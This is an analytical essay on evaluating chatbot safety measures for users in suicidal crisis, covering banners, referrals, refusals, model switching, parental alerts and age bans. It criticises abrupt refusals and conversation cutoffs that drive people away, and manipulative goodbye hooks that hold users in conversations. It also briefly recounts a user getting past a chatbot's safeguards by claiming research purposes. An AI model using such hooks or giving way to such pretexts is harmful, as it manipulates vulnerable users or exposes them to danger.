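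People who reach help don't always benefit from it, and some have nobody to call or have already had bad experiences with crisis services. A chatbot could also nag people until they contact someone just to make it stop. Evaluators would therefore need to measure distress as well. Someone who calmed down during a long conversation would then count as having benefited from it, but the length of the conversation alone would not count as a benefit.

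Regulators could also prohibit manipulative replies to a goodbye, whatever effect they have on departures. The rule would need careful wording, because a good crisis counsellor might ask "Before you go, are you safe tonight?", even though the question has the same form as the hook that worked best in the experiment and puts some pressure on the user to answer. One possible rule is that a chatbot may ask about safety once, must not claim to need the user or hold back information to keep them there, and must let them go if they decline to answer.

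The company should not choose the value of h, whatever measure is used. A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to say that leaving is dangerous, while one worried about lawsuits has a reason to say that leaving is harmless, because a prompt referral is easy to defend in court.

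## What should be counted for each kind of intervention?

Redirection is one of the measures that companies use to protect people in crisis. The mildest is a banner that users can dismiss, and the strongest is a ban on users below a certain age. An evaluator has to count different people for each measure. A banner affects only the users who see it, but a policy of alerting parents can also silence teenagers who know about the policy and never trigger an alert. An age ban removes many people who were never in danger.

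| Measure | Risk it aims to prevent | How people may leave or conceal | Comparison that would show this | Evidence on departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner beside a continuing chat | The user does not know where to get help | Closing the session, rewording later messages | The same reply with or without the banner | No published figures |
| Referral within the reply | The user relies on the chatbot alone | Dropping the subject, closing the session | The same number with or without an offer to keep talking | Two trials of older systems |
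| Refusing dangerous information | The chatbot helps someone make an attempt | Asking another system, disguising the request | Two ways of refusing | Tests of replies only |
| Switching to a more cautious model | A less careful model gives a harmful reply | Leaving the product, hiding emotion | Either of two models that pass safety tests | Tests of replies only |
| Ending the conversation | A conversation keeps getting worse | Switching systems, giving up on help | Ending the chat or closing only one subject | Individual accounts |
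| Alerting a parent or trusted contact | Nobody close to the user knows of the danger | Unlinking the account, concealment | Random invitations, or strict and lenient reviewers | Studies of broken confidentiality |
| Calling emergency services | The user dies before help arrives | Concealment | Strict and lenient reviewers | Studies of hospital patients |
| Barring a whole group | Children form harmful attachments or see harmful content | Giving a false age, switching systems | People just above and just below the age limit | Posts on public forums |

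### Banners and referrals

On Claude.ai, a detector separate from the chatbot can show a banner with crisis resources while Claude continues replying. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may offer a helpline or a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through dangerous moments. After a user sees the banner, it does not appear again for about two hours. Using or ignoring the resources does not affect the user's account.

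Because the banner does not interrupt the chat, it probably drives few people away. Some users may still close the window when they realise that software is scanning what they write, or reword their next message to avoid another banner. Anthropic could measure both effects by giving every flagged user a reply containing the same crisis number and showing the banner to a random half of them. A private survey would help to detect the rewording.

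The figures Anthropic published in December 2025 measure Claude's replies, not what users did next. Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations.

Anthropic designed the detector to respond to users in distress, fiction about suicide, and people asking how to help someone else. The novelist with the sad chapter is therefore meant to see the banner, and it would not be a failure if she closed it.

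Koko, whose app hosted the barrier-reduction trial, provides the safety plan, which users write by themselves in about five minutes. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for Partnership on AI, says clinicians work on safety plans with patients, so a plan that someone writes alone may be less effective. Giving each trial group a separate link would let Koko count the plans each group finishes.

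A referral within the reply is harder to overlook than a banner, and its form varies greatly. Saltz and Leibowicz show how chatbots answered a request for dangerous information. One expressed sympathy, listed four crisis resources and suggested talking to a friend, a doctor or a spiritual leader. Another apologised for being unable to help and gave a single web address. Counting referrals would give these replies equal weight, although the second seems more likely to end the conversation.

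### Refusing dangerous information

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Some people will leave to look for the information elsewhere, and others will disguise the request. Saltz and Leibowicz mention an essay by Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by claiming his question was for research.

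A company could compare two ways of refusing, such as a brief apology and a reply that declines the request but asks what has happened that day. This would show whether the manner of refusal makes people leave, but not how many leave because they did not get the information they asked for. No company could ethically test that by giving dangerous instructions to a random group of suicidal users.

Withholding the information can be justified even if it makes many users leave. Suppose 10,000 users at real risk ask for it. Refusing lowers their average risk of an attempt by one percentage point, but makes 30% of them leave without finding other help. Another 10,000 users at risk see a banner. Only 0.5% get help because of it, which lowers their risk by two percentage points, and 2% leave. In both cases, leaving raises a person's risk by one percentage point.

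| | Refusing dangerous information | A banner that few people use |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave without other help | 3,000 | 200 |
| Attempts prevented | 100 | 1 |
| Attempts caused by leaving | 30 | 2 |
| Net effect | 70 fewer attempts | 1 more attempt |
| Break-even point | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |

With these invented figures, the refusal drives away 15 times as many people as the banner but prevents far more attempts than it causes. The banner does slightly more harm than good because so few people use it. An evaluator who ranked the two by departures would wrongly choose the banner.

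The benefit of refusing depends on how easily people can find the same information elsewhere. If all 3,000 people who left found it, the refusal would prevent only 70 attempts and the break-even point would fall to 2.3 points. The calculation also does not justify refusing to discuss the person's distress.

### Switching to a more cautious model

When a conversation becomes sensitive, OpenAI can switch it from the user's chosen model to a safer one. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* describes a "safety router" that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models. The switch may prevent a harmful reply, but the user may notice that the chatbot suddenly writes differently.

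In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI chatbots that seemed relevant to teenagers. Some users used words of grief to describe a companion that had changed. One wanted the old character back, with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Moving a user to another model during a crisis may be briefer than a permanent change to a product, but it happens when the user is already upset. Some users might learn to write less emotionally to stay with the model they prefer.

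If two models both pass the company's safety tests, it could choose at random which one answers flagged users. It could also transfer all flagged users and tell only a random half why the tone had changed. The available figures describe replies, so they cannot show whether people leave. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. That estimate combines the effects of the transfers, an improved default model and other safeguards.

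OpenAI has since made it harder for users to escape this caution by opening a new chat. A separate model writes short safety summaries of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In difficult tests across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39%. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but it tested this on everyday chats. People in crisis may react differently if they learn that the chatbot keeps these summaries, and some may move to a rival product.

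### Ending the conversation

Anthropic gave two earlier Claude models the ability to end chats with users who persist in abuse or harmful requests, mainly as part of its research into whether AI systems might have welfare. It directs Claude not to end a chat when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. By contrast, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy in early 2026 was that if a message seemed very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini would redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

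When an intervention ends the chat, every user leaves, so the exit rate can't show whether it did harm. Evaluators should instead count how many people then start another chat, switch systems, contact a person or give up. Anthropic could observe part of this, because a user can start a new chat immediately after Claude ends one. It should also check the ended chats for crises that Claude missed, since a desperate person may swear at a chatbot that keeps repeating the same hotline number.

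Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be a harm. The evidence is mainly individual accounts, like the RedNote post that Ni and Yang discuss. A company could compare ending the chat with refusing to discuss only the dangerous subject, in cases where clinicians consider both responses acceptable.

### Alerting a parent or trusted contact

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that trained staff review signs of possible self-harm and contact the parents if they find acute distress, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

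Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that teenagers can turn the controls off, but OpenAI then tells the parent. A teenager who wants to avoid both the alerts and that notice could keep the linked account for homework and open another for everything else, so she would seem untroubled to both OpenAI and her parents.

Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate a Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Human reviewers then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send an alert, which includes none of the chat. The warning gives users a chance to reach out themselves, but they can also respond by taking back what they wrote. If many users say they were joking right after the warning, some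 of them are probably hiding their thoughts.

OpenAI told NPR in 2026 that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter and several other users had never received a prompt to set it up. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said people in its peer support groups had wanted something like it. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, thought people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be more reluctant to sign up. If both are right, the feature will mostly attract people who already have someone to confide in, and they would probably fare better than other users even if the feature did nothing.

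OpenAI could avoid that bias by inviting a random group of users to set up the feature, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not. Suppose 10% of the invited group and 1% of the other group sign up, and 0.9 percentage points more of the invited group tell someone about a later crisis. If the invitation had no other effect, the feature's effect on the people who signed up because of it would be

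0.9 percentage points ÷ 0.09 = 10 percentage points

However, a user who learns about the alerts from the invitation and declines them may become more guarded, so the researchers would need to survey the people who declined as well.

If each case goes to whichever human reviewer is free, researchers could also compare teenagers whose cases went to strict reviewers with those whose cases went to lenient ones. Emanuel and colleagues used differences between emergency doctors in the same way. This comparison would miss teenagers who kept quiet for fear of an alert, so researchers would also have to survey all the teenagers with linked accounts.

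An alert system that fails can also do harm. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But any failures would do harm, because some teenagers would keep quiet for fear of an alert while others would disclose their thoughts and get no help.

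### Calling emergency services

In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was referring self-harm cases to the police or connecting users directly to human support. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's warning system could alert emergency services if necessary, but OpenAI said in its announcement that it was still working out when to contact them, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached.

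Sending emergency help could save someone who has already begun a suicide attempt, but it could also endanger people. Saltz and Leibowicz report particular concern about minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. People who avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation might avoid chatbots too. An evaluation would therefore have to count injuries during the emergency visit and assess what the person is willing to disclose afterwards, and whether other users disclose less once they hear about the policy.

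Nobody could randomly withhold an ambulance from people in imminent danger, but differences between reviewers would again help measure the effect in borderline cases. The closest evidence we have, from involuntary hospitalisation in Pennsylvania, suggests that compulsory measures can do harm in such cases. That evidence does not apply to someone who is certain to die without help, for whom even a large loss of trust would be a small harm by comparison.

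### Barring everyone under 18

Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats. The company faced several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

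Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed support age restrictions. One user told a chatbot they were underage, but it continued with sexual language. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a chatbot almost every day. Other users thought age restrictions went too far. One wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until it excluded minors, and another left a platform over face verification. The researchers inferred users' ages from the text and paraphrased the posts to protect the users' privacy. Such posts show possible harms and benefits but not how common they are.

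The company's own records would make its ban on open-ended chats with minors look completely successful. It would find no suicidal disclosures in such chats with known minors, because it no longer allowed them. Some teenagers would still be having open-ended chats under false ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the platform's age checks as weak and cites anecdotal reports that minors still get in. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 may also lose whatever protections the company had designed for teenagers.

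Others will have moved to different chatbots, which may be no safer. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Anthropic's classifiers flag Claude users who say they are under 18, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. So a suicidal 16-year-old has a reason to hide her age from Claude, even if she is honest about everything else.

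Researchers could have estimated the bar's effects by comparing people just above and just below the age limit. Someone who turned 18 in early November 2025 kept access, while someone who turned 18 in December lost it. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, so a difference in distress, loneliness or use of other chatbots over the next few weeks would probably have been due to the bar. If half the younger group had kept access by lying about their age, the difference would have shrunk by about half. The comparison would also reveal little about 13-year-olds, who lose access for years.

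Character.AI planned to reduce minors' use over the month before barring them (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). If it had chosen at random which teenagers lost access first, researchers could have run a better test by comparing them with those who still had access. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (KQED, 2026, *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*), which makes it less likely that anyone will follow up the teenagers it excluded.

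Most of those teenagers were presumably not suicidal, so suicide attempts alone would be too narrow a measure. An evaluator would also have to count regained sleep and schoolwork, fewer sexual conversations, and the comfort that some users lost.

### Referring people without closing the conversation

Several proposals try to avoid a choice between redirecting people and talking to them. One is to ask people what stops them from using a crisis service and respond to the reason they give. It is the only one with randomised evidence from people at risk of suicide. The Koko trial found that more people reported using a service, but the Dutch helpline trial found no increase in clicks.

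A simpler intervention is to offer a choice of services, as Claude's banner already does when it shows both a helpline and a safety plan. The evidence for this is professional opinion and surveys of why people do not call. A trial would need to count the people who reached any service, because a second option might only move people from one service to another.

There is better evidence for handing users over to a person, though it doesn't come from chatbots. In a "warm handoff", a provider directly connects the patient to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They question whether a chatbot's handoff could be "warm" in the same sense. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

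A chatbot could stay with the user until a counsellor answers, which might help people like those in the Australian trial who gave up while on hold. An evaluator should count everyone who was offered the connection, including those who left the queue.

### The community-helper principles

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, want chatbots to behave more like community helpers. These are teachers, religious leaders and other laypeople who learn to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with support. The researchers adapt six principles from this work:

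- Ask directly about the person's level of risk, and respond in proportion.
- Stay engaged before and during a referral, without encouraging dependence.
- Look for practical next steps together.
- Offer some immediate support, such as making a safety plan or practising a call to a crisis line.
- Discuss mental health openly and do not refuse difficult topics.
- Be honest about privacy and about the chatbot's limits, including that trained people are more reliable.

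They argue that a standard hotline referral can be counterproductive when the user was not looking for one or has had a bad experience with such services. A teenager describing her distress for the first time may take the referral as a dismissal and be less willing to seek help again. Community helpers would instead look for support the person might use, such as a local peer group or help with housing.

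This is a reasonable argument, but the paper presents no trial of a chatbot that follows the principles. The comparison with human helpers is also weak in one respect, because a teacher can look for a pupil the next morning, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to return. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge the danger of over-reliance and limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents. They also want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention.

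They suggest that governments protect developers from some liability if their products follow agreed design guidelines. This could remove a reason for companies to send people away too quickly. But if the protection depended only on following the guidelines, a company would have little reason to find out whether the guidelines worked. Regulators could make the protection conditional on following up on the people who left.

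### Compassionate completion

Ni and Yang propose a more detailed procedure, the Compassionate Completion Standard, to replace abrupt refusals. It has ten steps:

1. Explain the chatbot's safety rules before a crisis arises.
2. Slow the conversation down when a risk appears, without stopping it.
3. Acknowledge the person's feelings.
4. Explain in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic.
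5. Offer two to four safe options, and ask what would make reaching out easier.
6. Respond to the strength of the person's feelings in a steady, unscripted tone.
7. Make clear that the limit comes from the chatbot's design and is not the user's fault.
8. Plan the next step together, such as what to say to a helpline.
9. Check that the plan suits the person.
10. Summarise what they have done, and explain how they can return.

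The procedure includes a question about barriers and a choice of services, so the existing trials bear on parts of it. Nobody has shown that the whole sequence works. Besides prolonging dangerous conversations, the risk that Ni and Yang raise, it could lose people before they learn where to get help, because a helpline first appears among the options in the fifth step. If steps two to five each took one message, and 10% of the remaining users left after each of the first three, only 73% would ever see those options:

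0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A developer could avoid this by giving a crisis number in the first reply and using the later steps to help the person act on it. The final step, telling users that they can return, may spare them a sense of rejection, but it may also encourage them to rely on the chatbot. A trial should not count their return as a success unless they are also less distressed or in touch with other help.

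A factorial trial, which varies several features independently, would reveal more about which of the ten steps matter than testing them all at once. Every user would receive a crisis number immediately, and the researchers would separately randomise whether the chatbot asks about barriers, whether it offers a choice of services and whether it offers a direct connection to a counsellor. With 4,000 users, each of the eight resulting versions would go to about 500 people, but the researchers could still judge each feature by comparing the 2,000 people who received it with the 2,000 who did not. They could then remove any feature that made people leave without leading more people to get help.
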